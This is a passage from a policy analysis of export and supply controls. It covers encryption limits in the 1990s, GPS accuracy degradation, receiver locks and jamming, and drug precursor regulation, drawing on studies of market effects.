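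The bigger problem was that people had little reason to buy a Clipper phone. The phones cost over $1,000 each, while software could increasingly encrypt data for almost nothing. Buyers also had to trust a secret cipher and a government database of keys. Criminals, the people the government most wanted to listen to, were unlikely to choose a phone it had announced it could tap. Only AT&T ever made a full product based on the system. The related card did better within the government, where the Defense Department specified 750,000 encryption units of that type for its messaging system in 1995.

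Officials then tried to get similar access through software. In October 1996, they offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if the companies promised to develop "key recovery", in which a private firm or other trusted party would keep a spare key. Licences lasted six months, so a company that made no progress could lose its permission. That December, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996) also moved commercial encryption out of the category of arms.

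More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is doubtful how many wanted it. The chief executive of one member, RSA Data Security, attacked the idea in *The New York Times* the following year. The plan also needed other governments to cooperate. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. American products that gave the government access would have competed with foreign products that didn't.

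### The evidence against the limits

The National Research Council's study was awkward for the administration because many of the panel's sixteen members had worked in government, and thirteen received security clearances. After eighteen months, the panel concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harms. It recommended making DES easy to export and relaxing the controls gradually, though it did not recommend abolishing them.

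In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how little protection DES now gave by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It used a machine that tried 88 billion keys a second, which it had built from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips in less than a year and for less than $250,000. The previous record, 39 days, had required tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet.

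At that speed, searching every 56-bit key would take about nine and a half days, so the machine found the right one after trying roughly a quarter of them. A 40-bit key would have lasted at most 12.5 seconds. A 128-bit key could take around 10²⁰ years, billions of times the age of the universe. Faster codebreaking hardware could not restore the government's position, because users could stay ahead by choosing longer keys.

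The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the export controls and had reason to make DES look weak, but its machine did decrypt the fixed message set by the contest. In January 1999 the foundation and a worldwide team of volunteers found another 56-bit key in nearly 23 hours (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999). The White House had already agreed in September 1998, two months after the first demonstration, to let companies export 56-bit products without a licence or a key recovery plan.

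The best evidence that encryption was available abroad comes from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999). The researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products about equally good on average.

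A count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. Much of the survey's new information came from web searches and company websites, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign encryption was weaker than labeled. Still, the German firm Brokat, one of the survey's examples, benefited from the rules. It sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market.

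Foreign encryption products did not disappear after the United States relaxed its export controls. Schneier's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* found in 2016 that 546 of 865 encryption products came from outside the United States.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules on different grounds. The government allowed exports of hash functions, which can show whether data has changed but do not encrypt it. Bernstein wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption tool. He could not get permission to publish it electronically, so in 1995 he sued the State Department with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support.

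In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She found the licensing system to be an unconstitutional prior restraint because it required people to get the government's permission before they could speak. When the government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, she struck those down too.

Another judge, in Washington, had taken the opposite view in March 1996, dismissing a case brought by the engineer Phil Karn. Karn could freely export a printed book on cryptography, but the State Department refused to let him export a disk containing the same code. Because of this distinction, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published the design of its codebreaking machine only on paper.

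An appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The panel never heard it, because the government changed the rules first and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

### The January 2000 rule

Vice President Al Gore announced looser export rules for encryption in September 1999, and they took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers, and sell widely available retail products to foreign governments as well. Most commercial products still needed a technical review. Programmers could put freely available source code on the internet if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address, and they did not have to check who downloaded it.

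Exporters still needed a licence to sell specialised products to most foreign governments, and the United States kept its restrictions on seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. Diffie and Landau call the rule a clever compromise, because the large communications systems that governments run are the NSA's main targets. In October 2000, a second set of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended the separate treatment of government buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

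Determined users had been able to get strong encryption since at least 1991, when PGP was released. By 1999 a foreign company could buy it from hundreds of suppliers, so bypassing the export controls had become routine within about eight years. The controls held back ordinary users of American mass-market software the longest, although these were never the users the government was most worried about.

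### Why the government gave in

Jarvis and Martin think lost sales were decisive. Nearly all their interviewees cited industry's objections as an important reason key escrow ended, and the co-chair of the administration's encryption committee called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute estimated the likely losses from export controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range too wide to be of much use. Baker said that nobody looked closely at the companies' claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products, and the argument may have worked because officials had no good way to contradict it.

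Caution is also warranted because the interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and several had worked for or alongside the companies. They were also talking mainly about key escrow, which the administration gave up around 1997, while the export limits lasted more than two years longer.

Foreign availability is hard to separate from lost sales, since American companies could lose customers only if those customers could buy elsewhere. It also changed the security argument. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that officials would rather foreigners bought an American product that the officials understood than a foreign one they knew nothing about. Open-source software made the problem worse, because volunteers in many countries could add encryption to a program without a manufacturer applying for a licence.

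The courts probably mattered less. The encryption committee's co-chair said briefings to the president never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, called the rulings the main driver, but he was unusual among the interviewees. By 1999, however, an appeals court had ruled against the government, so the legal threat was more serious when the government rewrote the export rules. Diffie and Landau say the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court decision.

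Pressure from Congress explains the timing better. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, and had passed all five committees responsible for it. The White House announced similar changes before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau argue that this let the administration keep more control over the details than a new law would have. They add that Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

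Intelligence agencies may also have been able to accept defeat because they had other ways to get around encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described BULLRUN, a secret NSA programme to defeat encryption. Its methods included putting weaknesses into commercial products and influencing technical standards. A British document from 2010 said the effort had been under way for a decade. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* presents the programme as a response to the spread of encryption after Clipper failed, and Jarvis and Martin suggest much the same. Given those dates, BULLRUN looks more like a result of the retreat than its cause. But the NSA approved the 2000 changes, and confidence in other methods may have made that easier.

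Encryption gave police less trouble than they had feared. Blaze cites the official report on American wiretaps for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy or the key on a computer they could reach. This method works against a particular suspect, but it doesn't help an agency search everybody's messages at once.

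### The weak modes that stayed behind

The export limits caused damage long after the government withdrew them. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. Software from the 1990s often included a weak "export-grade" method so that it could work with products sold abroad. Many developers left it in place after 2000, and hardly anyone noticed.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that let someone able to interfere with a connection make vulnerable software fall back to a 512-bit RSA key of the kind the old export rules had allowed. RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 an attacker could crack a 512-bit RSA key in hours and then steal passwords and other private data. Kehl and colleagues report that the flaw affected connections between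 Android or Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites.

Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, which also forced connections down to export-grade keys but attacked a different key-exchange method. Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws directly on the decision to make separate domestic and export versions. Developers also deserve some blame for leaving the weak option switched on for fifteen years, but they would have had little reason to write it without the export rules. The people it exposed in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules had never been meant to restrict.

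## GPS receivers, 1983 to 2026

Satellite navigation depends on someone launching satellites, unlike encryption, which anyone with a computer can use. For years the United States had the best navigation satellites, those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which it built for its armed forces. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan's administration then promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free once it was ready.

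The same signal could guide an enemy's missiles, so the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate and encrypted a better one for its own forces and allies. Export rules also led manufacturers to build in a lock that disabled receivers above certain speeds and altitudes.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. The signal travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the receiver can work out how far away the satellite is from how long the signal took to arrive:

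distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time)

The distance to one satellite puts the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. The receiver needs a fourth satellite because its clock is cheap and inaccurate, and an error of a millionth of a second would put every distance out by 300 metres. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. It can also calculate its speed, so a manufacturer can program it to stop working above a set speed.

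GPS receivers pick up the satellites' signal without sending anything back, so the operator doesn't know who is using it and can't cut off one person. To limit use, the operator has to change the signal for everyone, restrict the receivers, or interfere with reception in a particular area.

### The degraded civilian signal

The designers of GPS expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). But in experiments the civilian signal was accurate to 20 to 30 metres, according to the blog post *Understanding Selective Availability* (2008).

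The Defense Department responded with Selective Availability, which added small, constantly changing errors to the satellites' timing. A timing error of a third of a millionth of a second puts a distance measurement off by 100 metres. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* gives the resulting civilian accuracy standard as 100 metres or better, 95 per cent of the time. Military receivers with the right key could remove the errors.

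The Defense Department switched Selective Availability on in March 1990 and off again within months because of the Gulf War. American and allied forces had too few military receivers, so many soldiers used civilian ones.

Civilians could also correct the errors with differential GPS. A ground station at a precisely known location measures the errors in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction. Nearby receivers have almost the same errors, so they can use the correction to remove them, whether natural or deliberate. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections along the American coast, which removed errors that another part of the government had added. The errors still affected anyone out of range of a station, so PocketGPSWorld's *GPS Selective Availability lifted 10 years ago* goes a little too far when it argues that these services made the policy pointless.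 But a hostile government could have set up its own stations.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Existing receivers immediately became more accurate without modification. The government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week* reported a proportionally larger improvement at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, where 95 per cent of position readings fell within 45.0 metres before the change and within 6.3 metres afterwards.

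The timing was a surprise because the Defense Department had expected to review the policy every year until 2006, as Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) points out. Competition was probably part of the reason. The head of NASA flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the change, and an Inside GNSS writer who was there thought the message was aimed particularly at Europe. European governments were then deciding whether to build their own system, Galileo, and they went ahead even though a more accurate free American signal made the cost harder to justify.

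In 2007 the United States decided to buy next-generation GPS satellites that could not degrade the signal, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

### The speed and altitude lock

The limits in GPS receivers come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. Its members agree on a list of missile-related goods, and each member enforces the list through its own export laws. Hobbyists often mistakenly call the limits "CoCom limits", after the Cold War export committee.

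The July 1994 list, published with the U.S. government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993), included receivers that could navigate at more than 515 metres per second (1,000 knots) and above 18,000 metres (60,000 feet). American manufacturers had reportedly suggested these figures to distinguish their ordinary products from anything that could guide a ballistic missile.

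Exporters needed a licence for a receiver that worked beyond the limits, so manufacturers chose to program their products to stop giving a position there. The electronics could often still work beyond the limits, and some manufacturers would remove the restriction for approved customers, such as engineers putting a receiver into orbit.

The 1994 rule applied only to receivers that could exceed both limits at once. Some manufacturers cautiously made their receivers stop working at either limit. This causes problems for people who fly weather balloons, which move slowly but often climb above 30 kilometres.

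A rough calculation shows which weapons the lock could affect. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed v can travel at most v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The MTCR is mainly concerned with missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. For a ballistic missile, that range requires a speed of about:

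v = √(9.8 × 300,000) ≈ 1,700 metres per second

This is more than three times the limit, so a locked receiver would stop working for much of the flight. But most cruise missiles fly at about 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, so a limit low enough to disable their receivers would have disabled those in airliners too. To fill this gap, the 1994 list covered any receiver designed or modified for large unmanned aircraft, but an ordinary receiver that somebody later put in a missile would not have been covered when it was exported.

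The altitude limit has since been removed. MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) covers receivers designed or modified for use in the air if they can navigate at more than 600 metres per second, about 1,170 knots. American rules use the same test. In *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, Kim (2022) explains for the Commerce Department that ordinary commercial receivers fall into a much less restricted category. Some manufacturers still build in limits close to the old ones because few of their customers need to exceed them.

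Software has made the speed limit in GPS receivers easier to avoid. A conventional receiver does most of its work on a dedicated chip running the manufacturer's program. In a software receiver, a radio turns the satellite signals into digital data and an ordinary computer does the rest. Researchers had working versions by the late 1990s, and programmers later published complete ones online. These programs have a speed limit only if the programmers include one, and other people can edit the code to remove it. The 1994 list also excluded information already in the public domain from its definition of controlled technology. American officials faced much the same difficulty with published encryption code.

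To build a guided missile, someone who has a receiver without a lock still needs an engine and a steering system that can use the receiver's position data. The receiver can also easily lose the GPS signals in flight, because a rocket's acceleration rapidly changes the frequency at which they arrive.

### Rival satellites and the encrypted signal

Russia completed its own system, GLONASS, in 1995, let it decay, and restored global coverage in 2011. Europe's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. Many phones now use all three alongside GPS. If the United States degraded its civilian signal again, most users could rely on the other systems.

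American regulators responded by extending their controls on military receivers to every satellite navigation system, according to Inside GNSS's *ITAR Controls on Military GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016). But the controls cannot stop a Chinese factory from making a BeiDou receiver. China is not a member of the MTCR, although it has similar missile export controls of its own.

The encrypted American signal has held up much better than the speed lock, and nobody is publicly known to have broken it. A receiver needs a secret key to use the signal, and the United States changes the keys regularly, so a stolen receiver soon becomes much less useful. Everything needed to remove the speed limit is already inside the buyer's device, but the buyer has to keep getting new keys from the American government to use the encrypted signal.

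The reason for protecting this signal has changed. In 2021 the government renamed it from the Precise Positioning Service to the Protected Positioning Service. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) explains that greater precision no longer provides a critical military advantage. The signal is now valuable mainly because it works better under deliberate interference. It is also much harder to fake without the key.

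### Jamming

When the United States gave up Selective Availability, it said its military would develop ways to deny GPS to enemies in particular regions, according to another official page, *Selective Availability*. GPS can be denied locally because its signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are very weak when they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that receivers report a false position (spoofing). Spoofing is one reason designers of location checks for AI chips have mostly looked for methods that do not use satellites.

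Jamming shifts control from the device to the place where someone uses it. It works on receivers from any country, with or without a speed lock, and an army can jam rival satellite systems as well as GPS. It also affects every civilian user in the area, and any government can do it.

GPS interference is now common. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 incidents from January 2023 through September 2024, or about 57 a day. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The two figures are hard to compare because one transmitter can affect many flights.

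On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS within a 19-minute period. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) traced the source to sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, thinks the source was probably a Russian naval ship (*Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands*, 2026).

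GPS interference also affects ships. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 vessels found 22 spoofing hot spots. Interference also happens far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January 2026 when it affected ships approaching Long Beach.

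### Anti-jam antennas

One defence against jamming is a controlled reception pattern antenna, or CRPA. It combines the outputs of several small antennas so that signals from the jammer's direction largely cancel out, while signals from satellites elsewhere in the sky still get through. For years the United States treated the better ones as munitions. The rules covered, for example, an antenna that could adapt in under a second to weaken interference by more than 35 decibels, a factor of about 3,000.

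In January 2025 the State Department announced that it would take controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) for navigation off the munitions list. It said that civilians increasingly needed them and that other countries that made them did not control them as munitions. The final version, the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), took effect on 15 September. It also exempted satellite navigation systems from a broader entry on counter-jamming equipment that could otherwise have undone the change. Some military anti-jam systems are still on the list, according to K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025).

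Adaptive antennas for GPS receivers are now under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, but exporters may still need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018) required a licence to send a receiver with an adaptive antenna to any country but Canada, with some exceptions. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) still covers airborne receivers specially designed to resist jamming, unless they are for civilian services.

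RNTF's *US ITAR excluding CRPA antennas for PNT* (2025) argues that the old rule held back American manufacturers for years and left users more vulnerable than necessary. The argument is convincing for airlines and shipping companies. But the United States gave up degrading GPS worldwide partly because it could jam an enemy locally, and these antennas make local jamming less effective. The best reason for relaxing the rule is that enemies can get the antennas elsewhere. Russia already fits them to attack drones.

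### What the limits still do

A hobbyist with an ordinary receiver will notice the lock only in a very fast rocket or, with some models, a high balloon. A small drone used to attack a building will never reach the limit. The lock might delay an amateur group trying to build a fast guided missile, since they would need to find an unlocked receiver or adapt some software, but the rest of the missile would probably be much harder.

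A state can write its own receiver software or guide its missiles without satellites. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's movement from its launch point, and American and Soviet missiles relied on it for decades before GPS was complete. The MTCR controls those instruments too, and good ones are harder to make than receiver software without a speed limit. Export licences may also slow a poorer state's missile programme and let prosecutors charge the front companies that buy parts for it.

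A hostile state still cannot use the encrypted American signal, but it may be able to get a substitute from an ally. China has reportedly given Pakistan access to BeiDou's military service. A state without such an ally would have to rely on the open signals, which American forces could jam in a war. Its missiles would then need anti-jam antennas or good inertial guidance to stay on course.

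## Drug precursor chemicals, 1988 to 2026

Chemists published the recipes for methamphetamine and fentanyl decades ago, so governments try to keep the ingredients away from illegal producers. Most of these ingredients have ordinary uses. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the usual starting materials for American methamphetamine in the 1990s, are also cold medicines, and plastics factories use some of the same solvents as cocaine producers.

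Strictly speaking, a precursor becomes part of the finished drug. An essential chemical helps make or purify the drug but does not end up in it. Laws restrict both, and officials often call both precursors. The controls rely on sellers checking their customers and governments checking the sellers, because nobody can build locks into chemicals the way manufacturers built them into GPS receivers.

### How governments list a chemical

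The main treaty on precursor chemicals is the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which governments adopted in December 1988. *Drug precursor developments in the European Union* (2019), a paper from the EU's drug monitoring agency (EMCDDA), describes the treaty's two lists. Table I contains chemicals that producers can readily turn into a drug or cannot do without. Table II contains other solvents and processing chemicals, which have looser controls.

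A government or the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors how countries apply the treaty, can propose adding a chemical. The board then assesses how much illegal producers use the chemical and how much lawful industry needs it. If two-thirds of the members of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote in favour, countries have 180 days to bring it under control.

Each country then writes rules for its own companies. In the EU, a firm that trades in the most sensitive chemicals must have a licence, have each customer declare what the chemical is for, keep records for three years, and report suspicious orders. Exporting countries notify importing countries of upcoming shipments through an online system, which carries about 35,000 notices a year. If officials in the importing country doubt that an order is genuine, the exporting country can stop it.

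These checks seem to work on the chemicals they cover. The EMCDDA reported that the main listed ingredients for amphetamine and ecstasy rarely turned up in the EU, although European laboratories were still producing both drugs.

### Unlisted replacements

The laboratories had switched to chemicals that were not on the lists. A producer who can't buy a listed ingredient can order a similar unlisted one and get the same result with an extra step. The unlisted chemical is cheaper, and the buyer runs little risk of losing the shipment or going to prison.

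European amphetamine producers repeatedly turned to chemicals that were not yet controlled. Police first found laboratories using the chemical APAAN between 2009 and 2011, and European seizures of it passed 40 tonnes in 2013. The EU listed it that December, seizures fell to 11 tonnes the next year, and the UN listing took effect in October 2014. By then a replacement, APAA, had appeared in Europe. The UN commission did not vote to list APAA until March 2019, more than six years after it was first detected. A third chemical, MAPA, had been on the market since 2017, and authorities had seized more than 10 tonnes of it by August 2019.

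Both times, the replacement was available before the UN acted. The EMCDDA suggests that suppliers may have introduced MAPA because they expected governments to list APAA. Some of these "designer precursors" have no lawful use, so governments can ban them without hurting legitimate companies. But customs officers first have to recognise a substance they may never have seen. Similar substitution happens with gun parts and, much more slowly, with chipmaking machines.

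### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

The best-measured case is methamphetamine in the United States. A 1989 federal law required wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and give the government 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. It did not cover medicines, so producers could still make the drug from tablets. Over the next eight years, Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) extended the controls to plain ephedrine tablets, then to products that mixed ephedrine with other ingredients, and finally to pseudoephedrine.

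In mid-1995 the government also shut down suppliers that were diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared drug prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the closures. They also looked at other drugs, which the shortage should not have affected. If heroin and cocaine admissions had fallen too, the cause would probably have been something more general.

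Methamphetamine tripled in price, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by half, and admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

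The high price lasted four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months, as producers found other supplies. Halving hospital admissions for part of that time was still a large gain for a control that did not put users in prison.

### Cunningham's studies

James K. Cunningham and his colleagues studied many more regulations, using the same method each time. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviews twelve of their studies, which cover 26 measures in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The studies mostly used monthly figures for things like purity, arrests and hospital admissions. In simplified form, their model is:

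yₜ = Nₜ + ωSₜ

Here yₜ is the figure for month t, and Nₜ is the model's prediction from the earlier trend, the season and the previous months. Sₜ is 0 before the regulation starts and 1 afterwards, so ω is the estimated change in level. In a simple comparison of averages, an existing downward trend could look like the effect of a new law, and this method is designed to avoid that. It cannot separate the effect of a regulation from that of something else that happened in the same month, so most of the studies also checked other drugs or neighbouring states.

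After the 1989 law, methamphetamine purity fell by about 17 percentage points and related hospital admissions in California fell by 35 per cent. Purity started to recover after three years. After the 1995 rules on ephedrine tablets, California admissions fell by 48 per cent, but they began to rise again after six months. The 1996 rules on mixed products had no measurable effect, possibly because large producers hardly used those products. When the rules were extended to pseudoephedrine in 1997, California admissions fell by 53 per cent.

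The tablet rules took effect in August 1995, just after the supplier closures that Dobkin and Nicosia studied. Both teams found that purity fell by about 70 percentage points, and they were probably looking at the same shortage. There is good evidence that producers lost access to their main ingredient that year, but it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the law and how much from closing the suppliers.

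Cunningham's most surprising results are for cocaine. In 2006 the United States restricted sodium permanganate, a substitute for a chemical cocaine producers had used until the 1989 law restricted it. Afterwards the price of cocaine in the United States doubled, its purity fell by 35 per cent, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. The market had recovered little even seven or eight years later.

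Giommoni doubts that the permanganate rule caused all of this. Cocaine takes roughly 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, but the studies assume that the rule affected street prices immediately. Colombia also put more effort into disrupting production and trafficking in 2006, after Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister, and cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent between 2006 and 2009. The economist Jonathan Caulkins has said that this is either the most important drug policy research of the century or wrong. Because of the timing problem, the cocaine results should carry less weight than the methamphetamine results.

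### Pharmacy rules and Oregon

After 2000, American lawmakers concentrated on pharmacies. Small producers were sending teams from shop to shop to buy cold medicine, so states limited how much each customer could buy and made pharmacies keep the medicine behind the counter. A federal law imposed similar rules in 2006.

Oregon went furthest, requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine from July 2006. *Controlling Precursor Chemicals*, a White House summary from the Office of National Drug Control Policy, called the results impressive because methamphetamine laboratory incidents in the state fell from 190 in 2005 to 12 in 2010. Nationally, such incidents rose from 6,095 in 2007 to 11,239 in 2010.

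Most of Oregon's improvement may have come before the prescription rule. Cunningham's team found that the state's May 2005 rule, which made pharmacies lock the medicine away and record each sale, cut laboratory seizures by 47 per cent. They found no further effect from requiring prescriptions, perhaps because so few laboratories were left. Mississippi still had many laboratories when it introduced a prescription rule in 2010, and seizures there fell by at least half.

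State pharmacy rules did not make methamphetamine scarce, but they reduced the number of home laboratories, which meant fewer fires, poisoned houses and children living among toxic chemicals. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the rules cut the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no change in the drug's price or in how much people used. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker also found that a prescription law left prices unchanged, and suggested that production had moved out of state.

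Much methamphetamine production moved to Mexico. Freylejer and Orr estimated in 2023 that the pharmacy rules more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. In the areas nearest the Mexican border, imports then rose from about 60 per cent of the market to between 75 and 85 per cent. Prices rose 62 to 83 per cent less than they would have without the extra imports.

Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned nearly all uses of it in 2008. Producers there switched to another precursor, P2P. Their product was weaker at first, but they learned to correct this. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* puts the average purity of crystal methamphetamine at 94.9 per cent, higher than before the 1995 shortage. DEA chemists examined a smaller group of 706 samples in more detail and found that 98.4 per cent came from P2P.

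The United States began controlling bulk ephedrine in 1989, and the market was recovering within about three years. By 2023, large producers were routinely bypassing the controls. The rules now mostly hold back Americans who would otherwise make small amounts at home.

Producers can also go back to an ingredient they had given up. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN drug agency's 2026 World Drug Report, describes how producers relied increasingly on P2P and related chemicals between 2014 and 2021. Governments then added more of those chemicals to their control lists, and after 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two chemicals made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

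Seizure data cover only what police found, which may differ from what producers used. The pattern also varies by region, and P2P chemicals still dominate in Mexico and Europe. Even so, governments evidently can't stop enforcing an old control when producers switch to a new chemical. The list of controlled chemicals keeps growing, which was also one of the problems with Cold War export controls.

### What the effective measures had in common

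*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* is a 2025 systematic review of this research by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray. They started with 11,289 search results and kept only studies that met minimum design standards, such as having at least three measurements before and after a regulation. That left 26 studies of 37 interventions, of which 14 were effective and 23 were not.

The table gives some of the effective ones.

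| Intervention | Drug | Change afterwards | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| US law on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US supplier closures, 1995 | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 50% | About 18 months |
| US sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, purity down 35% | At least 5 years; fall in use at least 7 |
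| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | US past-year use down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Fourteen out of 37 is not a reliable success rate. For example, the review counts the 1995 closures and the 1995 tablet rules as two separate successes. It also counts a pharmacy rule as effective if the rule reduced the number of laboratories, even if the drug stayed just as easy to buy. Twenty of the studies were American, and 23 dealt with methamphetamine.

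The success rate varied by type of intervention. Five of the ten wholesale rules worked, compared with seven of the 25 retail rules and both company closures. In 2007 Mexican authorities took action against Unimed Pharm Chem, a pharmaceutical company they accused of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. Mexico's ban on the chemical the following year had much less effect, probably because producers were already switching away from it.

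Giommoni and colleagues give three reasons why the other interventions failed. Some interventions restricted chemicals that producers weren't using. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin, but producers were buying pure acetic anhydride, which the 1989 law already covered. Other interventions targeted small laboratories, while large producers supplied most of the market. In the remaining cases, producers found new sources or trafficking routes.

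Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in arrests or poisonings after the Czech Republic tightened its rules on cold medicine in 2009. Small producers had dominated the Czech market, but organised criminal groups became more involved because they could bring in medicine from neighbouring countries. If large groups can bypass a control more easily than small producers, the control can leave the large groups with less competition.

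The effective interventions took away an ingredient that large producers were using and couldn't quickly replace, usually at a point where a few companies handled large quantities. How long the effect lasted depended on how easily producers could adapt. Methamphetamine producers can change their method or move to another country. According to the review, effects on their market typically lasted between four months and two years, although some of its own results show longer effects. Heroin and cocaine producers depend on crops and have fewer chemical alternatives.

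None of the studies in the review looked closely at enforcement. A rule may do very little until inspectors start visiting warehouses, so nobody knows whether the successful rules were better designed or just better enforced. The most recent intervention dates from 2010, before designer precursors were common, and none of the studies covered fentanyl.

### Fentanyl and the fall in overdose deaths

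Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin, so traffickers can supply a large market with small quantities of chemicals. Chinese companies used to sell the finished drug. During President Trump's first term, China agreed to restrict fentanyl and related substances, and Mexican criminal groups began making the drug with Chinese precursors (*China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

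Opioid deaths in the United States then fell faster than almost anyone had expected. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* gives totals of 79,002 for 2023 and 53,772 for 2024, and incomplete figures for 2025 were below 40,000. In January 2026, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argued in *Science* that a sudden supply shortage was one important cause of the decline, and that Chinese action against precursor sellers might have caused the shortage.

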